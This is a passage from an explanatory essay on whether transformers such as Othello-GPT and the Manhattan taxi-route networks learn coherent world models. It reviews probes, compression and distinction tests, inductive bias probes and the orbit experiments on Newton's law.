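This partly supports both sides of the dispute over Othello-GPT. Liu and colleagues consider shortcuts valid ways to carry out a step-by-step computation, so the fact that a network doesn't replay the steps is no reason to deny that it tracks the state. But a shortcut can depend on intermediate quantities, such as the number of 1s, that aren't part of the state. If the network has learned the shortcut only for common values of these quantities, it will fail on rare ones.

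One could test Othello-GPT in the same way, using legal games in which such quantities take unusual values, such as games where the same discs flip back and forth far more often than in random play. The rules and the possible boards would stay the same. High accuracy would suggest that the network's method is close to exact, while a sharp drop would support Mitchell's view that it is brittle.

### A short recipe for a long list

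A third reply is that the contrast between rules and algorithms may not hold. A circuit takes inputs of only one size, so a method that works for every size needs a family of circuits. If the circuits could be unrelated, the answers could be built into each one. Complexity theorists rule this out by requiring that a single program can generate them all. By analogy, if a short program could generate Othello-GPT's long list of rules, the list might be an algorithm in parallel form.

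Such a program is easy to write for legal moves. It goes through every ordered pair of squares that lie on the same row, column or diagonal and are at least two steps apart. The first square must be empty, the second "mine" and every square between them "theirs". This generates all 1,036 patterns the 2024 team counted. The neurons in the team's analysis covered most of them.

The evidence about how the model builds the board is less favourable so far. Jim Maar proposed a set of flipping rules that had a short description of this kind, but when he tested them, he found little sign that individual neurons follow them. This counts against those rules, though perhaps not against rougher ones that also have a short description.

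A more direct test would compare the network's rules for lines that are equivalent by symmetry. Reflecting the starting position across either long diagonal, or rotating it by half a turn, leaves it unchanged. In random games, a disc played on A4 therefore flips discs on B4, C4 and D4 as often as a disc played on D1 flips discs on D2, D3 and D4, and the same holds for the corresponding lines from H5 and E8. A network that had learned a general procedure should have similar rules for all four lines, with similar exceptions, while one that had learned useful rules one at a time might have a single simple rule for one line and several overlapping rules for another. The decision trees in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* would be a natural starting point for this comparison.

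### Does a patchwork amount to understanding?

Philosophers have asked a related question about understanding. In 1981, Ned Block described Blockhead, an imaginary machine that behaves intelligently only because it looks up every response in an enormous memorised table. The example suggests that behaviour alone can't establish understanding, and that one has to look at what produces it. Millière and Buckner compared language models with Blockhead in 2024. Othello-GPT isn't a Blockhead, since it predicts the right moves even for edited boards that no game can reach.

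But a system can have more than a lookup table without having a compact theory. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. A system has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, and state-of-the-world understanding if it represents how things currently stand. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that unifies many facts. They use Othello-GPT as an example of state-of-the-world understanding because it updates its representation of the board as the game goes on.

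Their example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. It first memorised its training examples, and much later began to solve new ones almost perfectly by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. The change depended on a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions. This fits Mitchell's suggestion that compact models come from constraints, which could be tested by training much smaller Othello networks, or networks with a stronger penalty. If these developed more uniform rules, the patchwork would be partly a result of Othello-GPT's spare capacity.

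Beckmann and Queloz also answer a sceptic who compares the board to a jet stream in a climate model. An expert could detect jet streams in the model's output even if no variable in the model stands for one. They reply that a linear probe can read the board in Othello-GPT, which shows an intelligible structure where the sceptic would expect "spaghetti code". This is a good argument about how the network stores the board, but it doesn't extend to how the network computes it. Later in the paper, they list the A4 rule and the clock neurons as part of a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. They worry about trust, because good performance doesn't reveal whether a system relied on a unifying principle or on many shortcuts, and the two may fail in different places.

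Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system understands some property of a target if

- it contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target,
- the model tracks the property without memorising it,
- stable links connect the parts of the model to the parts of the target, and
- the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

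Freeborn concludes from the probes and edits that Othello-GPT meets all four conditions. Like Mitchell, he draws a comparison with astronomy, but his conclusion is more lenient. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations, and Freeborn credits him with a limited understanding. Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood still more because he could derive the ellipse. On this view, a patchwork of rules lowers the degree of understanding but doesn't remove it.

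Freeborn argues that deep learning models in general have real but "fractured" understanding. He borrows a test from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins independent claims, so that evidence for one doesn't support the others. Othello-GPT seems to fall between monstrous and unified. Evidence for the A4 rule gives no obvious support to a rule about the opposite corner. But both rules contribute to the same board, which the neurons that detect legal moves use. This is why editing one disc can make several moves legal and others illegal at once, almost always as the rules of Othello require. If separate rules led straight from past moves to legal ones, there would be no single place to make such an edit.

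## Does the network treat two routes to the same board alike?

If Othello-GPT bases its predictions on the board position, it should predict the same continuations after the moves C5, C6, D6 as after D6, C6, C5, because both sequences lead to the same position. Probes and edits examine one position at a time, so they don't test this. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested it using only the predictions of the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained. The network trained on synthetic games passed almost perfectly, and the one trained on championship games failed.

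### When two positions are the same

The test treats a game as a deterministic finite automaton, the kind of step-by-step process that Liu and colleagues studied. Such an automaton has a finite number of states, one starting state and a fixed rule that gives the next state after each input. Any illegal move leads to a reject state that the automaton can never leave. A city's street map can be treated the same way, with intersections as states and turns as inputs.

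The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, implies that two states are different only if some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. If no such continuation exists, the smallest automaton for the game merges them into one state.

The continuation that separates two boards can be longer than one move. Suppose Black opens with C5 in one game and D6 in another. The boards differ, but White has the same three legal replies on both (C4, C6 and E6), so a list of legal next moves does not distinguish them. The two-move continuation C6, D6 does, because it is legal after Black opens with C5 but not after D6, when that square is already occupied.

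Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with exactly the right set of next moves in every state has recovered the whole game. Being nearly right about the next move guarantees much less, as they show with a simplified Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a column is a legal choice as long as it has room. Now take a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened before. It contains no information about the board. But if the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can have 1,001 different heights, only one of which is full, so the share of states with no full column is

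(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

In all of these states, every move the model proposes is legal. A test of next moves would rate it nearly perfect.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. A trained network gives every move a nonzero probability, so they count a continuation as accepted if each of its moves gets more than 1%.

The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The network generates 30 complete continuations of the first sequence, and the pair passes only if the network also accepts all 30 after the second. Compression precision is the average share of pairs that pass.

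The distinction test uses two sequences, s₁ and s₂, that lead to different states. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ and illegal after s₂. If s₁ is C5 and s₂ is D6, then C6, D6 belongs to B. Let B′ be the network's version of this set, the shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. Then

- distinction recall is the share of B that the network accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂, and
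- distinction precision is the share of B′ that is in fact legal after s₁ and illegal after s₂.

A network with low recall misses real differences between boards, while one with low precision separates them by the wrong continuations. Both the compression and distinction tests are necessary. The uniform Connect 4 model, for example, treats all boards alike, so it would pass every compression test, but its distinction recall is zero.

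### The two Othello networks

For the Othello compression test, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and picked boards that occurred in at least two of them. In a sample that small, two games rarely share a board after about ten moves, so the paired sequences are mostly short openings. The continuations, however, extend through the rest of the game.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
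|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The experimenters also had each network play out games by choosing its most probable move, but with a fixed probability they replaced that move with another legal one. In some games the replacement was random, and in others it was the legal move the network ranked lowest. The table gives the share of games in which the network made no illegal move.

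| Network and replacement | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship, random | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Championship, lowest-ranked | 100% | 70% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Synthetic, random | 100% | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Synthetic, lowest-ranked | 100% | 98% | 99% | 96% | 97% |

This strongly supports the world-model reading for the synthetic network. The network had to recognise the same board when it was reached by different routes, and it kept predicting legal moves in games full of moves to which it assigned low probability.

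Vafa and colleagues write that the earlier tests had rated the two networks alike. Both did well on them, but the championship network made far more illegal predictions, and probes read its board less accurately. Small error rates also add up over a game. If errors were independent, a network that is wrong 5.17% of the time would get through 58 predictions without a mistake in only about 5% of games. The championship network had about the same success rate when a tenth of its moves were replaced at random. Its 100% without detours may be weak evidence, since a network that always plays its top choice from the same start repeats the same game.

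The championship network's compression score of 0.00 shows that the network does not treat two routes to a board exactly alike, but it doesn't measure how differently the network treats them. Each pair of routes is tested on thirty continuations of around 50 moves, or about 1,500 predictions, and a single prediction below 1% fails the pair. If such failures were independent, one in every 250 predictions would be enough to lower the score to about 0.002. The synthetic network passed the same test 98% of the time.

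### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For the paper's best-known result, Vafa and colleagues used the pickup and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as N or SW, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes on maps with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks between random points.

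All three networks produced valid routes between new pairs of points at least 96% of the time. The first network's routes were the shortest possible in 97% of cases.

| Training routes | Legal top predictions | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
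| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network could tell different places apart, but when two routes led to the same place, it failed half the time to accept the same continuations after both. The network's compression score was 100% when the test covered only the next turn.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without it. The maps contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors in following a correct map could explain these flaws, they corrupted true routes at the same error rate as the random-walk network's. The map drawn from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one.

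Detours had very different effects on the three networks. In MIT's news article about the work, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Keyon Vafa says accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 67% when 1% of streets close. The experiment replaced 1% of the network's turns rather than closing streets, and the figure fits only the networks trained on shortest paths. With 10% of turns replaced at random, the first of these two completed 8% of its routes and the second 3%, while the random-walk network still completed all of them. It completed 97% with half its turns replaced and 74% with three quarters replaced.

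### Inside the random-walk network

The compression test uses only outputs, so it cannot show where a failure comes from. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found a good map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations of rides passing through it to get a direction representing that place. With these directions, they could identify 99.6% of intersections correctly at least nine times out of ten. When they replaced one intersection's direction with another's, the network usually chose the turn that led to the goal from the new place.

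They then repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, both routes decoded to the same, correct intersection. The network had encoded that the two routes ended in the same place, and the failures arose later, during the long continuations.

To confirm this, Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.983 when the goal was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away, although the two routes still decoded to the same intersection in 99.8% of all cases.

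Their explanation is interference. The network stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, the direction for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the network then outputs a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal is weakest when a ride has gone on for a long time and is still far from its goal. Such states made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides. In the test rides used to draw the map, they made up 5.4% of the states but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. Adding the correct position back after every move raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, which still leaves nearly a third of the pairs failing.

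For the random-walk network, though not the others, this weakens the inference from a distorted drawing to a distorted internal map. In the network trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections.

The score of 0.50 is also partly due to short training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer for six passes through the random walks instead of one, and it scored 0.65. A version also trained to predict its own next internal state, which rewards it for summarising the past compactly, scored 0.71. With three quarters of turns replaced at random, the ordinary transformer completed 85% of its routes and the other version completed 95%. Predicting several tokens ahead did not improve compression in their experiment, although *Toward Consistent World Models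 with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it did, with a small drop in distinction precision.

### Why random games teach more than expert ones

In both Othello and Manhattan, the network trained on random behaviour recovered more of the state. In the MIT article, Vafa attributes this to random players showing the full set of possible moves, including bad ones that champions would avoid.

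With random games, the training objective rewards the network for finding exactly which moves are legal. In expert games, terrible legal moves are almost as rare as illegal ones, so the network gains almost nothing by telling them apart. It gains more from learning which moves experts prefer, and rough knowledge of the board may be enough for that. The 1% threshold sharpens the contrast because it counts legal moves that experts hardly ever play as rejected.

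Expert games also visit fewer positions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* uses coverage to reconcile the Othello and Manhattan results, by arguing that a model recovers the structure of the world to the extent that predicting its training data requires it. But covering the taxi problem takes more than visiting every street, because each state pairs a current intersection with a destination. There are about 21 million such pairs, and the random walks rarely included the long, distant rides on which the network failed.

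The synthetic Othello network also trained on far more games, so the amount of data is a competing explanation. The taxi data help a little to separate the two explanations. The network trained on routes with simulated traffic was much larger than the one trained on plain shortest paths and had ten times as many examples of the same kind of route, but its compression score was no better.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained chess networks on either 500,000 random games or 500,000 high-quality human games. Against an opponent making random legal moves, networks trained on random games made an illegal reply in 95% of games, compared with 82% for those trained on human games. When the opponent instead played the moves that the network itself rated most likely, training on random games gave the better result, with illegal replies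 in 42% of games compared with 51%. Increasing the number of random games to 10 million reduced the 95% figure to 67%. Variety probably explains part of the gap between the two Othello networks, but the chess results are a good reason to doubt that it explains the whole gap.

### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people and three seats. A statement such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. To test compression, they gave a model two different lists of statements that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether various further statements were consistent with each list.

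| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The paper's text puts every model at or below 40% for compression, but the larger Qwen model scored 53%. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but failed about four in five compression tests. Each test used five further statements, and one inconsistent answer meant failure. If the answers were independent, GPT-4 would score 21% by contradicting itself on about 27% of statements. That is a high rate for such a small puzzle, but these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the scores are only of historical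 interest.

### What happens after an illegal move

An automaton sends every illegal move to its reject state. Othello-GPT trained only on legal games, so it never saw an illegal move, and it isn't obvious that its activations would register one. Cao and colleagues examined whether they do in the synthetic network in November 2026.

They first measured how often the network breaks the rules by itself. The probability of at least one illegal move by move 58 was 7.1%, so the average risk at any single move is far lower. A larger share of the sampled games, 11.5%, actually contained an illegal move. The 7.1% calculation drops each game once it breaks a rule, and the games that remain are probably safer. Neither figure contradicts the near-perfect scores from 2024, because those tests ignored any move with a probability below 1% or looked only at the network's top choice.

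Cao and colleagues then put illegal moves into transcripts and sorted them into three kinds:

- moves to an occupied square
- moves to an empty square that enclose no opposing disc
- moves that would be legal only if it were the other player's turn, a special case of the second kind

A linear probe on the activations at the inserted move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another probe, which classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for chance. The network's activations therefore carry information about which rule a move broke, even though the training data contained no illegal moves. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information.

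Probes need labelled examples, so the team also looked for a sign of illegality that requires none. They measured how far the activations z travel from one move to the next:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

After adjusting for the stage of the game, they compared the steps just before a move with those just after it. Unusually short steps suggested an illegal move. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance. The detector reached 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 on the features of a sparse autoencoder. It worked better for moves that enclose nothing (0.76 on raw activations) than for moves to occupied squares (0.60). Perhaps the steps shrink because a move that encloses nothing leaves the network with no discs to flip, but Cao and colleagues did not test the cause.

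This is a weak way to detect illegal moves. At the best threshold for the raw activations, it catches about two thirds of them and wrongly flags about a third of legal moves. It also can't classify a move until several more have been played.

### Is exact recovery too much to ask?

Under the formal definition, a model recovers a game only if it accepts every legal sequence and no illegal one. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 theorem by Gold to object that this is impossible to learn from examples, even for languages that a finite automaton can describe. A learner sees only legal sequences, so if it settles on too large a set, no further example will contradict it. They argue that the attainable goal is soundness, meaning that everything the learner generates is legal, even if it never generates some legal sequences. They take this from a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who also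 helped develop the compression test.

The theorem is about learning classes of languages, including infinite ones, from examples that may arrive in any order. Othello is a single finite game, and random games contain more information than a list of legal sequences. A typical position has about ten legal moves, each played about a tenth of the time, so a move that never appears in positions of a certain kind is probably illegal there. Expert games provide much less of this evidence. The objection is a good reason not to require a score of exactly 1, but it doesn't explain the gap between 0.98 and 0.00.

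Balogh and Jelasity's other complaint, that the 1% threshold is arbitrary, is harder to dismiss. For the random-walk taxi network, lowering the threshold from 10% to one in a million raised compression from 0.16 to 0.99 and cut distinction recall from 1.00 to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues reply that none of the taxi networks scored well on every measure at any threshold. That supports their ranking of the networks, but the individual scores still depend heavily on the threshold.

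Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by searching for a legal game after which the network's top choice is illegal. One such game is enough to prove a network unsound, and they found some for every chess network they trained. The synthetic Othello-GPT is also unsound by this standard. When Vafa and colleagues replaced half its moves with the ones it ranked lowest, it made an illegal choice in 3% of the games.

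## Does what the network learned carry over to new rules and new tasks?

A network could represent the board accurately, use it to predict moves and recognise the same position whatever moves led to it, yet be no better than an untrained network at learning anything else about Othello. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this by training networks on new tasks. They compare the problem to the step from Kepler, who could predict planets' positions, to Newton, whose laws predicted them equally well and also solved other problems. In an MIT news article about the work, *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says Newton offered "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

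### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn when several fit the data. Suppose a network is trained on a hundred Othello games, with labels that depend only on the final board, and then has to label other games. If its bias is toward functions of the board, it should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position.

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe, though it isn't a small classifier like the probes described so far. They give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune a network on 100 partial games labelled this way. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, which here can change all its weights. They then record the labels the network predicts for other partial games, and repeat the procedure with 100 sets of random labels. No one could work out the correct label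 for a board missing from the examples, so they measure consistency instead of accuracy.

Let φ(x) be the board that game x leads to, and m(x) the label the network predicts after fine-tuning. The two scores are probabilities over pairs of games and sets of labels:

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether the network treats equal boards alike, and D-IB whether it treats different boards differently.

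This example uses four short games. The games C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both lead to board A. Rotating every square by half a turn gives F4, F3, E3 and E3, F3, F4, which both lead to board B. Each task reveals the labels of C5, C6, D6 and of E3, F3, F4, and three learners then label all four games. The first gives the same label to games that lead to the same board. The second gives the same label to games whose opening captures run in the same direction, which is along a row for C5 and F4 and along a column for D6 and E3. The third gives every game the label of C5, C6, D6. The table lists their answers in the order in which the games appear above.

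| Labels of A and B | Goes by the board | Goes by the opening capture | Gives one answer to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Even the ideal learner has a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labels for two boards match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In this example, with D-IB given second, the ideal learner scores 1 and 1, the learner that relies on the opening capture scores 0 and 0.5, and the learner that always gives the same answer scores 1 and 0.

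### The Othello scores

Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games. The transformer had 12 layers, compared with Othello-GPT's eight, and its top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. The other four types update a running state with each move. For comparison, the team ran the same test on untrained networks of each type.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
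|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining on Othello moves did not improve the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike (R-IB), and it lowered the score for telling different boards apart (D-IB). This counts against the world-model reading. In the other four model types, pretraining raised R-IB by between 0.13 and 0.40 but lowered D-IB.

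The trained transformer looks especially bad because the untrained one did so well, and the test's design may have helped the untrained one. In random games, two move lists that lead to the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a learner could score well by checking which squares players have used. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues built the test from 210 openings that all contain the same ten moves. But they also scored the shorter games within these openings, 2,100 in all, and two of those will often contain different moves, so checking which squares players have used would still separate many boards.

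A result that doesn't depend on the untrained network is more worrying. When the team increased the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500, the pretrained transformer's D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853, but its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. With very few examples, a network may give nearly everything the same label, which raises R-IB and lowers D-IB. With more examples, a network that labels games by their boards should score high on both, but the transformer increasingly gave different labels to games that had reached the same board.

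The networks did better on a much simpler world, in which a walker moves along a corridor. Their scores were high when the corridor had two or three positions and fell as it grew to five. With five positions, pretraining raised the transformer's R-IB from 0.268 to 0.483, which was still the lowest of the five network types.

### Counting discs

Predicting random labels is an unusual task, because one board's label gives no information about the label of a similar board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three tasks that depend on the board more naturally. The table gives the transformer's accuracy.

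| Task | Untrained | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining helps a great deal on these three tasks, cutting the error rate on the first from 24.6% to 4.4%. All three come down to counting discs, which should be easy for a network that stores the board square by square in linear form. Storing the board this way helps much less when the labels are arbitrary, because the network then has to treat each whole board as a separate item. So what the transformer learned carries over to some new tasks about the board.

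Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on these counting tasks. They combine the scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), where higher is better, and report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without showing whether these are positive or negative. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes but with a minus sign, so networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate. The untrained RNN is an extreme case that strongly affects the correlations, but they stay negative without it. The untrained transformer has a better ratio than the pretrained one, 4.5 compared with 1.9, but does worse on all three tasks. On this evidence, the inductive bias probe is a poor guide to how useful pretraining will be for a new task.

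### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards that have the same legal moves, such as those after the openings C5 and D6, rather than learning in terms of the full board. A network trained only to predict legal moves can predict the next one without distinguishing such boards, though the difference may matter later in the game.

To test for this, the team fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. The team also calculated D-IB for pairs of different boards. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves, and the other four network types also scored lower when the legal moves were the same.

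So the networks treat boards with the same legal moves as more alike. Part of this could arise even in a network that relied on the whole board, because boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways. The grouping is also only partial, since a network that relied only on legal moves would score 0 on the first kind of pair.

Grouping boards with the same legal moves explains hardly any of the transformer's low D-IB. Its score was 0.624 over all pairs of different boards, and leaving out pairs with the same legal moves raises it only to 0.625. Grouping could still explain the low score if the network also groups boards whose legal moves only partly overlap, which this comparison doesn't measure.

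The MIT article goes further and says that Othello models do badly at inferring the overall arrangement of the pieces. That is hard to reconcile with the linear probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly from the original Othello-GPT. The fine-tuning results concern what a network relies on when it learns something new, and a network can contain an accurate representation of the board without relying on it.

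### Planets without gravity

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions over time. The transformer predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

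F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The team gave the network the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger experiment with about 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One was

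F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even mention distance.

To check that the task was possible, the team gave a simple method the true masses and positions, and it predicted the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. The data were therefore sufficient for a learner that already had the right variables, but the transformer had to extract those variables from a list of coordinates.

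The team also gave three language models from 2025 the sizes of ten forces from each of five solar systems. Most of the models' predictions were poor too, although the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

### Kepler's model instead of Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu, Sanborn and colleagues accept that the transformer failed to learn Newton's law, and they trace the failure to choices Vafa and colleagues made in setting up the network. (Ziming Liu was not involved in the 2022 work on shortcuts.)

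To train a network on orbits, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, which started as a random vector. The vectors for two neighbouring positions were therefore as unrelated at first as those for two distant ones. Othello-GPT also has to learn which positions are close together, but it has only 60 tokens. Liu and colleagues searched the trained orbit network for a direction along which the token vectors line up in the right order. The best one had an R² of 0.86, so the network had learned the positions only approximately, and they argue that it could not reliably work out distances from what it had learned.

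In a one-dimensional toy problem, they found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of different tokens and D the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling V makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and doubling D makes it about 2.2 times smaller.

The network still predicted positions almost perfectly, so a blurred map among the token vectors can't be the whole explanation. Later layers must have recovered much of the missing detail. Liu and colleagues' next experiments also suggest that a good map is not enough. They gave new transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. These networks predicted better than those given tokens, but what they represented depended on how much of the past they received as input.

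| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network represents the planet's elliptical orbit, as Kepler did, when given a long history of positions, but it represents the force, as Newton did, when given only two.

The two-position result is less surprising than it may sound. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

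r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The first two terms are simple sums of the two positions the network receives, so the acceleration is nearly the only thing left for it to compute. Cutting the history to two positions thus builds in a large part of the answer. It also made long-range predictions worse, so the network used Newton's approach only when it could not use one that predicted better.

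The experiment was also easier than the original in one respect. Every planet circled the same star, so the force depended only on position, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. Liu and colleagues measured success with linear probes, not fine-tuning, so they did not show that their network would pass the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed.

In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu questions what counts as failure, observing that people can predict the path of a flying ball without doing Newtonian physics. Several world models can fit the same data equally well, and if the only task is to predict planetary orbits, a model based on forces has no advantage over one based on ellipses. He suggests training on more varied tasks, since ellipses don't help predict chaotic motion.

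Vafa and colleagues could agree with most of this. Their test compares a network with one world model, which the experimenter has to choose, and they had already called it promising to build assumptions from physics into a network. Vafa told MIT that the team was asking only whether AI systems have got from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they can.

### Does fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to test?

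In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make a more direct objection: fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a bad result might mean that the experiment destroyed knowledge the network had before. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of extracting the force from it on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

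| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the network contained a good deal of information about the force, and full fine-tuning removed almost all of it. Internò and colleagues also found that the neurons that changed most became worse at tracking the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but still tracked mass as well as before. A network needs the distance to express an inverse-square law.

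They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the small experiment on our own solar system, but it does not obviously explain the five strange formulas, because in that larger experiment Vafa and colleagues drew the stars' masses from a range of 0.5 to 5.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted the gas poorly in a simulation of exploding stars, and linear probes found almost no trace of the gas's energy in them, with correlations of 0.2 at most. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the network learned about energy during fine-tuning.

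This is good evidence that failing a fine-tuning test doesn't show that a network has no model of the world. It doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues' main claim, because they define a foundation model as a learning procedure, and fine-tuning is part of that procedure. If a network loses its information about distance as soon as it starts on a new task, that information isn't carrying over, even if a probe could read it beforehand. Internò and colleagues have explained the failure more than they have disproved it, but their figures for the last layer do suggest that gentler training would do better.

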